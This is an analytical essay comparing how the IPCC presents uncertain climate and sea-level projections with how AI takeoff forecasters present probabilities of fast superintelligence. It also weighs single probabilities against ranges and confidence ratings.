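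Finally, the IPCC put the possibility of collapse on the main chart. Shaded bands show likely ranges. A dashed curve above them shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" and follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence range for very high emissions. The caption explains that the curve isn't part of a likely range. According to the text, a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" with very high emissions "cannot be ruled out". In the storyline described in the full report, ice shelves break up earlier than expected, instabilities start abruptly around Antarctica, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected. Together, these could add more than a metre.

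If the IPCC had published only one range, from 63 cm to 2 m, readers wouldn't have known that researchers were much more confident about some of the processes behind it than others. The problem is even clearer for 2300. With very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 m, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 m. Averaging the two would give about 8 m, which is outside both ranges.

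Other scientists do give a single probability for each emissions scenario. Horton and Grandey put the chance of more than a metre of sea-level rise by the end of the century at 16% with high emissions and 4% with low. These figures are easier to use, but the IPCC thought it couldn't reliably quantify how likely the poorly understood ice processes were to cause a higher rise.

The label "low-likelihood" may encourage readers to dismiss the possibility that the dashed curve is meant to show. The IPCC applies the label to outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues say that "not well known" is the important part here, but few readers will look up the definition. The flood experiment showed that calling a likelihood low makes most people think of reasons why the event won't happen.

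### Why the caveat belongs in the table

The IPCC summarises sea-level research, a national or state panel adapts the summary, and an agency then chooses a few numbers for building codes or flood defences. California's 2018 planning guidance chose its numbers by drawing boxes around columns in the state's 2017 scientific assessment. It recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and an extreme scenario, which assumed 2.5 m of global rise by 2100, for those with high risk aversion.

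Kopp and colleagues therefore favour putting both kinds of uncertainty in the main tables and figures, because people are more likely to notice and reuse these than the text. They also think assessments should explain what a "likely" range means, and they support tailoring advice to users' tolerance for risk. A takeoff forecaster who writes "our model leaves out chip production" five pages after the headline number should expect people to repeat the number without that caveat.

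There is a case against giving less certain projections the same prominence as others. Maryland's 2018 assessment put two sets of projections in tables in an early draft, then moved the less certain set to the text because readers might not see how much the confidence differed. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) warn in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* that planners who act on new results too soon may adapt badly and suffer "whiplash" when the science changes. They think an influential study that projected rapid Antarctic ice loss was not ready to guide near-term decisions. High-end figures do change. The US government's highest sea-level scenario for 2100 fell from 2.5 m in 2017 to 2.0 m in 2022.

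I think Kopp's side has the better argument for readers with a lot to lose, provided the less certain figures look different from the rest, as the dashed curve does. Someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station probably shouldn't ignore that curve, though it's fine to ignore when building a seaside café.

Nobody yet knows whether the 2021 design works. Kopp and colleagues call this an important research question. They would consider the design successful if future regional assessments interpreted the likely range correctly and considered outcomes well above it. They have a stake in the answer because all of them have worked on IPCC reports and several helped write the 2021 sea-level chapter.

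### How far the comparison with takeoff holds

A very fast takeoff resembles ice-sheet collapse in some ways. Both involve a process that could reinforce itself, that recent trends may not reveal, and that modelers can easily leave out. Leaving it out makes the range look narrower without reducing the risk. The forecasts are also similarly conditional. The IPCC's figure of almost 2 m assumes very high emissions, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. Each condition belongs beside the number it applies to.

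The evidence is very different, however, because glaciologists can measure ice as it flows and have a geological record. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was very likely 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900, the sea was likely 5 to 10 m higher than today, according to the IPCC. Modest warming can therefore eventually melt a huge amount of ice, though this doesn't show how much could be lost in a century. Scientists can also check their forecasts. Slangen and colleagues found the 2013 projections highly consistent with observations for 2007 to 2018. That supports the main range much more than it supports any estimate of collapse.

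For takeoff, we have METR's measurement of an early acceleration at one company, but we have no past takeoff to compare it with. By the IPCC's standards, even the main range of a takeoff forecast would probably deserve low confidence.

It is also hard to say what a main range for takeoff would include. Expanding water and melting glaciers caused about four-fifths of the sea-level rise between 1900 and 2018, so the IPCC can omit ice-sheet collapse from its main range and still say something useful. In a takeoff model, the whole forecast depends on the disputed process, which is AI's effect on AI research. If a forecaster removes it, the model predicts progress at roughly the old pace. That is close to what sceptics predict, though it would look like a cautious baseline.

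Some forecasters, such as Kokotajlo, also consider fast takeoff the most likely outcome. Even Erdil's 20% probability is too high to relegate to a footnote. If the two of them called fast takeoff a "low-likelihood storyline" in a joint forecast, they would be settling their disagreement in Erdil's favour without giving a reason.

The processes missing from a takeoff model could also make takeoff either faster or slower than projected, whereas the main worry for sea level is that the models leave out something that would make the rise larger. Lifland saw reasons why his takeoff model could be wrong in either direction. A dashed line on the fast side alone would leave out the possibility of a slower takeoff.

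Takeoff forecasters could keep the separate ranges but divide them by mechanism instead of by confidence. The main table might have one row for the case in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, and an equally prominent row for the case in which each takes longer. A forecaster could add a column showing how likely each case is, or say that experts disagree about the odds. The disagreement would then stay with the numbers when people copied the table.

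## What did climate scientists do when their models disagreed with other evidence?

The IPCC left ice-sheet collapse out of its main sea-level range because its models handled collapse badly. Its temperature models covered the main processes, but as a group they didn't fit the evidence from measurements and past climates. So in 2021 the IPCC published a temperature range narrower than the spread of its models. In 2013 it had done the opposite, treating its models' spread as too narrow. Takeoff forecasters also correct their model by hand, but they have much less evidence to guide them.

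### Models that ran hot

The disputed number was equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. This would take many centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. A related figure, the transient climate response, is how much the world would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, had doubled after about 70 years. It is always the smaller of the two.

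Since 1979 most scientists had put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The newest models before the 2021 report ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of those models were above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous generation.

Much of the increase came from how the models simulated clouds. A global model can't simulate small clouds directly, so modellers approximate them with simplified formulas. Several groups had used laboratory and satellite data to correct the mix of ice and liquid water in clouds outside the tropics, and the sensitivity of some of their models rose. Making one part of a model more realistic can make its overall result worse, for instance if the old error had been cancelling another.

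*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, an IPCC chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), compared the models with past temperatures. Total warming since the nineteenth century was a poor test, because a model can get it right by combining too much warming from carbon dioxide with too much cooling from air pollution. Both hot and cool models matched that record. Warming since the 1970s was a better test, because the cooling from pollution changed less over that period, and most of the hot models warmed faster than the real world. Modelling groups had also run a few of the hot models for the last ice age and two ancient warm periods, and the results did not match the temperatures that scientists have reconstructed.

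### Several lines of evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) combined the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and evidence from ancient climates. A sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The cooling of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C.

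The estimate from measured warming takes one line of arithmetic:

sensitivity = F₂ × T / (F − N)

Here F₂ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.93 watts per square metre. T is the warming so far, 1.03 °C in the period Forster and colleagues used. F is the total change in heating, 2.20 watts, and N is the 0.59 watts that the planet is still absorbing, mostly in the ocean. Subtracting N from F leaves 1.61 watts, which have produced 1.03 °C of warming, so 3.93 watts would produce about 2.5 °C.

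The uncertainty is large, mainly because nobody knows precisely how much pollution has cooled the planet. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C. The formula also assumes that the planet will keep shedding heat as efficiently as it has so far. Warming has been strongest in places that help the planet shed heat, such as the western tropical Pacific, and scientists expect that pattern to change. Allowing for this in one plausible way raises the estimate to 3.5 °C and widens the range to 1.7 to 13.8 °C. Measured warming is therefore good evidence against a low sensitivity but weak evidence for or against a high one, which is why the ice-age evidence matters so much.

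The IPCC used four lines of evidence in all:

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics of individual feedbacks | 3.4 °C | very likely 2.1–7.7 °C |
| Measured warming | 2.5–3.5 °C | very likely above 1.8 °C |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4 °C | very likely above 1.5 °C, likely below 4.5 °C |
| Observations that track sensitivity across models | 2.4–3.3 °C | very likely 1.5–5 °C |
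| All combined | 3 °C | likely 2.5–4 °C, very likely 2–5 °C |

The combined range is narrower than most of the others because each line of evidence can exclude values that another allows. If two independent lines each make a sensitivity below 2 °C unlikely, together they make it even less likely.

The IPCC also used judgment. It rounded to the nearest half degree and placed each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range, so the upper end, 4 °C, is halfway between 3 and 5 °C.

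Unlike earlier reports, the 2021 report did not count the models' own sensitivities as evidence. Models had already contributed to all four lines of evidence, so including them again would have counted them twice. Models also share code, sometimes entire components, so thirty of them provide far less evidence than thirty independent models would. And modelling groups often retune or drop a model that gives strange results before anyone else sees it, so the published spread partly reflects what modellers found believable.

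Forster and colleagues considered presenting climate sensitivity as deeply uncertain but decided against it. They thought it improbable that all the lines of evidence were biased in the same direction, and the answer did not depend on any single line. Neither reason would hold for takeoff forecasts, because their lines of evidence could plausibly share a bias and the answer would depend on particular ones.

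### The researchers who kept the plain average

To turn the assessed sensitivity into temperatures for each decade, the IPCC used three published methods to weight models by how well they had reproduced past warming. It averaged the results with those of an emulator (a simple, fast model that imitates the large ones) calibrated to match the assessed range. According to Carbon Brief, this gave 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming in 2100 than the plain average of the models, depending on emissions.

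However, the IPCC published corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level. Anyone studying rainfall in one region or the number of very hot days had to use the raw models, and many researchers averaged them equally, a practice known as "model democracy". In *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to follow the IPCC. They warned that many published studies already gave the hot models too much weight. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans under high emissions, with warming of about 5 °C by 2100 and 18 °C by 2300.

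Hausfather's group suggested two fixes. One is to use only models whose transient response falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This discards 40% of the models but closely reproduces the IPCC's temperatures. The other is to study what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reaches it. Researchers can then use all the models and estimate separately when the world will reach 2 °C. Takeoff forecasters could likewise separate what superintelligence could do to weapons research from how soon it would follow an Automated Coder (AC).

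Some scientists objected to setting the hot models aside. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Nature* with *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Hausfather's group itself wanted to keep them for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* offers a compromise that keeps every model but weights them so that together they match the IPCC's range.

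Recent warming can also be a misleading test of a model. It depends partly on natural swings that last for decades, so a model can match it by luck. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* found that allowing for one such swing raises the forecast.

### Calling a 90% range "likely"

In the IPCC's 2013 report, *Long-term Climate Change* (Collins, Knutti and colleagues, 2013) used 39 models for the highest emissions scenario. Their average warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 was 3.7 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. In a bell curve, the middle 90% of results fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the average, which here is 2.6 to 4.8 °C. The IPCC published this range but, as with sea level, called it only "likely" (at least a 66% chance).

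Research groups had volunteered the models, which were not a random sample and had not been chosen to cover the full range of possibilities. The models could share errors, or all omit something important, such as methane escaping from frozen deposits. Collins and colleagues therefore distinguished "model spread", how far the models differ from each other, from "model uncertainty", which includes how far they might all differ from the real world.

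They also had outside evidence for the size of the correction. The IPCC had used several kinds of evidence to judge that the transient climate response was likely between 1.0 and 2.5 °C, and the middle 90% of the models covered about the same range. The models' 90% range therefore corresponded to a 66% range in the IPCC's overall judgment.

Here is what the correction does to the numbers, if "likely" means exactly 66% and the bell curve still holds:

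| | Models at face value | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66% range | 3.0–4.4 °C | 2.6–4.8 °C |
| 90% range | 2.6–4.8 °C | about 1.7–5.7 °C |
| Chance of more than 4.8 °C | 5% | 17% |

The ranges become about 1.7 times as wide, but the average stays the same. The wider 90% range is an illustration, and the IPCC did not publish it. The published figures, 2.6 and 4.8, appear in both columns, so a reader who sees only those numbers can't tell whether the IPCC made the correction. Several sea-level planners misread a range of this kind.

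Widening a model's range is not always the right correction. Before 2021, the models' sensitivities did not cover all of the IPCC's very likely range, but a new generation of models then covered all of it and extended beyond it. In both reports, the IPCC worked out the correction by comparing the models with other evidence.

### What Lifland and Kokotajlo change by hand

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's output and each author's all-things-considered forecast, meaning the author's final view after allowing for what the model leaves out. Eli Lifland's figures for takeoff in December 2025 work out as follows:

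| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | His final view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

The IPCC's 2013 correction moved probability outwards to both extremes, whereas Lifland moved most of it into the middle row to account for particular omissions. The model left out AI's effects on chips and the wider economy, and the chance that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power.

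His correction to the arrival date of AC was more like the IPCC's. He made the median later and also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for unknown mistakes. He allowed less for mistakes than he had with the group's previous model because the team had tested the new one more thoroughly.

The takeoff correction is large. Suppose we treat Lifland's final view as a weighted average of the model and everything else he believes. The model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of AC, and he gives 60%. Even if everything else he believes made it certain, those beliefs would need 30% of the weight:

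0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 60%

If they made it only 80% likely, they would need 46% of the weight. Lifland didn't make his forecast this way, but the calculation shows how much of the 60% comes from outside the model.

Daniel Kokotajlo felt, contrary to the model, that AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. But he suspected his intuition was wrong, so he kept the model's median and made both early and late dates more likely. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. For takeoff, he started from the model with his own settings, moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end, and said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution.

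### Almost nothing to weight by

Climate scientists could test their models against 150 years of temperature records and an ice age, while takeoff forecasters have only a few early clues. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared events with the scenario in *AI 2027* and found that progress was at about 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. That is a fairly good result for the scenario, but it only tests predictions about the years before takeoff.

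METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a direct test so far, and the group's model had given the result less than a 4% chance. The group responded much as the IPCC had, by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. Requiring a match with one earlier estimate as well changed the median again. With only two observations, each can change the forecast a great deal.

A model's match with the evidence may also be misleading, as it was for the climate models that fitted the warming since the nineteenth century. One takeoff model could reproduce METR's figure by assuming that AI helps a lot but ideas quickly get harder to find. Another could reproduce it by assuming that AI helps less but ideas stay easy to find. The two models would give the same result for October 2026 but different forecasts for later dates.

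Independent lines of evidence would help, as they did for climate sensitivity, but forecasters have few of them. In August the AI Futures Project estimated how advanced an AI must be to count as AC in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But each method only changes one setting in the same model, and the dates are for the start of takeoff, so they don't show how long it would last. The forecasters aren't fully independent either. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of how long the speed-up takes to double partly because he respects the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

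With so little evidence, people who adjust a model may move it towards what they already believed. Lifland and Kokotajlo both forecast a faster takeoff than their model did, and Kokotajlo had been predicting a fast one for years. He also mentioned private information, which readers can't check, that pointed to earlier dates. This doesn't show that the adjustments were wrong, and leaving out chip production because no one has modelled it would also be a choice.

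Even whether past adjustments helped is hard to tell. With Lifland's settings, the group's *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC, in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he cited this as a reason to also move the new model's forecast later. But by November 2026 he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. If they are right, AI will have automated coding before either date, and the unadjusted model will have been closer. Both times, Lifland could compare his old forecast only with a newer one, because the event hadn't happened.

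Forecasters can make their adjustments easy to check later. In its 2013 report, the IPCC plotted the raw model ranges for 2016–2035 temperatures on the same chart as its own likely range, as Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows. A takeoff forecaster can do this in two sentences: "Our model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence comes within three years of an Automated Coder. I'd say 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production." Listeners who doubt the argument about chips can then use the 43% instead.

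## Should a takeoff forecast be a single probability?

In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after an Automated Coder. Some people think forecasters should give the public exactly this kind of number. Others would want a range of probabilities or a separate rating of the evidence, and some think nobody can justify putting odds on such an event. Lifland was probably right to give a number, but it would have been more useful if he had also said how much other reasonable estimates differ from it.

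### The case for a number

"A fast takeoff is a real possibility" is consistent with any outcome, so nobody can show that it was a bad forecast. Forecasters can score a numerical probability, and they often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecast gives a 30% chance that takeoff lasts under a year and another gives 5%. If takeoff does last under a year, the first scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, and the second scores 0.90. If takeoff is slower, they score 0.09 and 0.0025.

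The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasters for twenty years, and training in methods such as combining varied information has improved geopolitical forecasts. Tetlock also argues that forecasters can estimate odds for seemingly unique events by comparing them with past events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they don't think it extends to human extinction.

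Numbers also matter before anyone knows the outcome. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending more American troops to Afghanistan in 2009, his report didn't explicitly address the key question of whether they would raise the chance of success enough to justify sending them. An increase from 10% to 15% and one from 10% to 60% both count as "better chances", but they justify very different sacrifices.

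Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so two forecasts of 60% leave them near 60%. After two forecasts of "likely", however, they tend to conclude that the event is very likely. That would be sensible if each forecaster knew something the others didn't, but takeoff forecasters mostly work from the same few measurements, so three of them saying "likely" is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

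Giving a number can also reveal a forecaster's mistakes. The AI Futures Project knew that METR's November result was a serious surprise because its model had given it less than a 4% chance. If the group had written only that rapid acceleration was "possible", nobody could have said whether it had been wrong.

The outcome of takeoff can't show which forecaster had the better judgment, because there will be at most one takeoff and it can take many events to tell forecasters apart by their scores. For example, if events of some kind happen 30% of the time, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 10%, it would take almost 60 events before the first had a 95% chance of the better Brier score.

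### A range of probabilities

Lifland could explain why he preferred 30% to 2% or to 90%. It is harder to imagine what evidence would favour 30% over 25%.

Some philosophers and statisticians think a forecaster facing deep uncertainty should use imprecise probabilities. The forecaster keeps every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out, and reports the lowest and highest probabilities those distributions give the event. If three defensible models put the chance that takeoff takes a year or less at 10%, 35% and 60%, the forecast is "between 10% and 60%". This is a range for the probability, whereas "between six months and thirty years" is a range for the length of takeoff, which a forecaster can get from a single distribution.

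In an online exchange with a modeller, one advocate of this approach suggested a test for which numbers to include. If a forecaster choosing a median hesitates between 40 and 50 and can't find a reason to prefer either, the forecaster should keep both and everything in between. Some numbers can still be ruled out; the advocate thought, for example, that AI was advancing too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median for AGI. The modeller agreed that nobody could pin down the inputs precisely, but thought that using numbers made the reasoning more transparent than words would. The advocate replied that a range is also numerical, and that giving one is more honest if the forecaster's beliefs are that vague.

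The main objection to giving a range is that a forecaster can average over the models. Someone who considers two models equally good, one giving 10% and the other 50%, is already committed to a probability of 30%. Defenders of ranges reply that the forecaster may have no grounds for judging the models equally good. The two sides disagree about whether a forecaster can always say how much weight each model deserves. The IPCC faced the same choice with its ice-sheet models in 2021 and declined to assign weights.

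Ranges have practical problems too. A forecaster who can't justify 30% over 25% may find it just as hard to justify a lower limit of 10% over 8%. It is also hard to hold a forecaster accountable for a range, because "between 10% and 60%" looks acceptable whether or not the event happens, and a forecaster who wants to avoid looking wrong can always widen it.

### No number without a record or a theory

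The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think some forecasts should not influence public policy. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: with a record of similar events, with a reliable theory, or with personal judgment backed by past success. Asteroid impacts have both a record and a theory, since astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

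Forecasters have neither close precedents nor an established theory from which to calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents provide almost no evidence about whether someone will build superintelligence and lose control of it. Attempts at a theory have had to rely on assumptions, for instance that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. The remaining estimates rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

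In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They spent several months trying to persuade each other, but hardly any changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events. Estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

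Their argument is partly that a democratic government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and "an expert feels that it is 10%" is not such a reason. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because listeners can ignore them. Officials may also misjudge the number. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

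Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones can be useful, so Lifland's forecast is a different kind of target for their criticism. Their most striking calculation is about very rare risks, so it barely applies to a forecast of 30%. It compares a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart with the Brier score would take around a trillion forecasts, so people can wildly exaggerate very rare risks without anyone finding out.

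The absence of similar events and the vagueness of the outcome are as much of a problem for forecasting takeoff as for forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI captures something important, but people may never agree on the day ASI arrived.

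A reader of the essay objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast. They were confident that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but they had no record of similar cases to support that either. They argue in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for a ban, but it is less useful to an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for a fast takeoff, because preparing restricts nobody. Without a published probability, the official will still act on a guess, and others will find an unwritten guess harder to challenge.

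### Do detailed models make guesses look better than they are?

*AI 2027* came with long technical supplements, and one critic worried that readers would see "pages and pages of fancy numbers" and decide that they couldn't argue with serious experts. Another said that disclaimers couldn't solve this, because the citations, statistics and list of contributors made the forecast look precise despite them. This critic thought that everybody was guessing, and that hundreds of hours of work didn't make one guess more reliable than another. Others wanted the most important assumptions at the front of the public document. They argued that if a model includes the assumption that software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, its exact inputs hardly matter.

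One of the modellers shared the worry about undue authority and said he had tried to make clear how rough the model was. But he denied that it assumed an explosion. A substantial share of the simulations had no explosion, and the 90th percentile for the arrival of ASI was later than 2100. Sceptics could enter their own values and get a probability below 50%. He was reluctant to add more warnings because people outside the field might then decide the forecast was worthless.

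Because the model is explicit, people can check its equations in a way they can't check an intuition. This let the team find and correct a hidden assumption about software progress. Most of the public never sees the equations, though, so the critics are right that a model can make a forecast seem more authoritative without making it much more accurate.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by saying where the number comes from. For example, Lifland could say, "My model gives 26%, but I don't trust it much, and 30% is my own guess." This would appropriately sound much less scientific than a chart.

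### A probability and a level of confidence

The IPCC lets its authors rate the evidence separately from the probability. They first judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they judge whether agreement among scientists is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgments into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

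It is useful to distinguish a probability from the evidence behind it because the same probability can rest on very different evidence, as with a 30% chance of rain and a 30% chance of takeoff within a year.

If the IPCC followed its guidance strictly, however, it wouldn't simply attach "low confidence" to Lifland's 30%. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the rules. IPCC authors should give the probability of an event when their confidence is high or very high. If scientists understand the underlying processes poorly, authors should only describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. Lifland would probably have had to replace his number with "Takeoff could last less than a year (limited evidence, low agreement)".

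IPCC reports don't always follow these rules, and the results can be puzzling. The 2013 report stated with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely (at least 66%) between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and with only medium confidence that it was very unlikely (at most 10%) to be above 6 °C. But the first statement also implies, with high confidence, that the probability of values above 6 °C is at most 34%, although the report expressed only medium confidence in its direct statement about those values.

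In 2018, the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed attaching the confidence to the probability range instead of to the event. The two findings are then consistent: there is very good evidence that the chance is no more than about a third, and reasonably good evidence that it is no more than a tenth. A takeoff forecaster could similarly express more confidence in a wider range: "I'm fairly confident that the chance is between 5% and 70%. My best guess is 20% to 40%, but I have little confidence in that."

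After another scholar recommended against adopting the proposal, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defended the trade between confidence and precision. It blamed the opposition on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. A strict Bayesian expresses every doubt, including doubt about the evidence, in a single probability, and so doesn't need a second scale.

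### Trouble with the confidence scale

IPCC authors disagree about what the likelihood and confidence scales mean. Some treat them as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" both mean that a finding is probably true, and "likely, with low confidence" is close to a contradiction. Others treat likelihood as a model's output and confidence as a judgment about whether to believe that output.

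Teams also use the scales differently. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. That chapter also had almost half of the report's physical scientists, who more often work with models that produce probabilities. Some teams added their confidence ratings after writing the text, once they knew which findings would go into the summary.

Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors what probability ranges they associated with combinations of the two scales. These are the shares of answers that fell within the IPCC's official range:

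| | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The official range is the same in both columns, but "medium confidence" moved the answers towards 50%. Respondents therefore judged "very unlikely" outcomes to be more probable when the evidence was weaker. They had all worked on IPCC reports, so there is little reason to expect the public to do better. The survey didn't test numerical probabilities or low confidence. If the effect is similar, some listeners will take "30%, with low confidence" to mean something like 40%, and others may just hear "low".

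Low-confidence findings are fairly common in the chapters of recent IPCC special reports but very rare in the summaries for policymakers. One author explained that governments would ask why the IPCC was telling them things it had low confidence in. Takeoff forecasters would have almost nothing to report if they left out such findings, whereas climate scientists still have plenty.

One survey respondent thought the approach suited some subjects badly. In social science, this person wrote, the task is often to set out different perspectives, and "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" isn't a sensible question. Disagreement about takeoff is partly of this kind. Whether factories belong in the feedback loop is a question about which theory to use, and a single confidence rating can't describe the rival theories.

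### Which version helps someone decide?

Here is what each approach would do to "a 30% chance that takeoff lasts under a year":

| Approach | What the forecaster would say | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single probability | "I put the chance that ASI comes less than a year after AC at 30%." | Adds the two milestones |
| Range of probabilities | "Between 10% and 60%, depending on the model." | Withdraws the 30% |
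| No probability | "It could happen if AI keeps making its own improvement faster. Nobody can give justified odds." | Withdraws the 30% and adds a mechanism |
| Probability and confidence | "30%, with low confidence, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree." | Adds a rating and the reasons for it |

Suppose a government could avoid a loss of 100 by preparing for a fast takeoff, if takeoff lasts under a year. If the probability of such a takeoff is p, preparing is worthwhile on average when it costs less than 100 × p.

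| Cost of preparing | At 30% | At 10–60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Prepare | Prepare |
| 20 | Prepare | Depends on the model |
| 45 | Don't prepare | Depends on the model |
| 70 | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |

When the cost is 5 or 70, the range is more useful than "30% with low confidence". The government can see from the range that all the models lead to the same decision, so it can stop arguing about them. The word "low" isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't specify whether the right figure might be 25% or 5%.

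In the middle rows, the range doesn't settle the matter. The government needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case, and such rules can go wrong. Imagine two programmes. One gains 10 if takeoff is slow and loses 10 if it is fast. The other loses 5 if takeoff is slow and gains 20 if it is fast. Together they gain 5 or 10 whatever happens. But an official who considers them separately, and approves only programmes that do well on average at every probability from 10% to 60%, will reject both. The first does badly at 60% and the second at 10%. An official who used 30% would approve both. (So would one who used the range but considered the programmes together, which governments don't always do.)

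Confidence matters most when someone could improve the estimate. Suppose preparing costs 20, and the 30% is an average of two equally credible models that give 10% and 50%. If a study could reveal the right model first, the government would prepare only in the 50% case. Half the time it would pay 20, and half the time it would accept an expected loss of 10, for an average cost of 15. That is 5 less than preparing straight away, so the study is worth up to 5. If the 30% instead reflected pure chance, like the odds on a die, no study could change it, and paying for one would be a waste.

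A forecaster can therefore do better than either version by saying "about 30%, though reasonable models give anything from 10% to 60%". Other people can score the 30% and use it when the range doesn't settle a decision. The range shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of model. The experiments on trust also supported giving a central estimate with a range, though they tested measured quantities rather than probabilities.

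Some listeners will still reject any probability for an event like this, and arguing about the philosophy of probability is unlikely to persuade them. They can instead plan around what would make takeoff fast, what has already happened, and which measurements would show a fast takeoff coming. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence.

### "Plausible" in an international report

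The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio led it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its executive summary describes three paths for AI progress to 2030 as "plausible": it could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

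A later chapter describes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The chapter calls all four plausible and gives each a historical parallel instead of a probability. For example, passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, whereas DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

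The same chapter does include some probabilities from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. The executive summary includes none of these figures.

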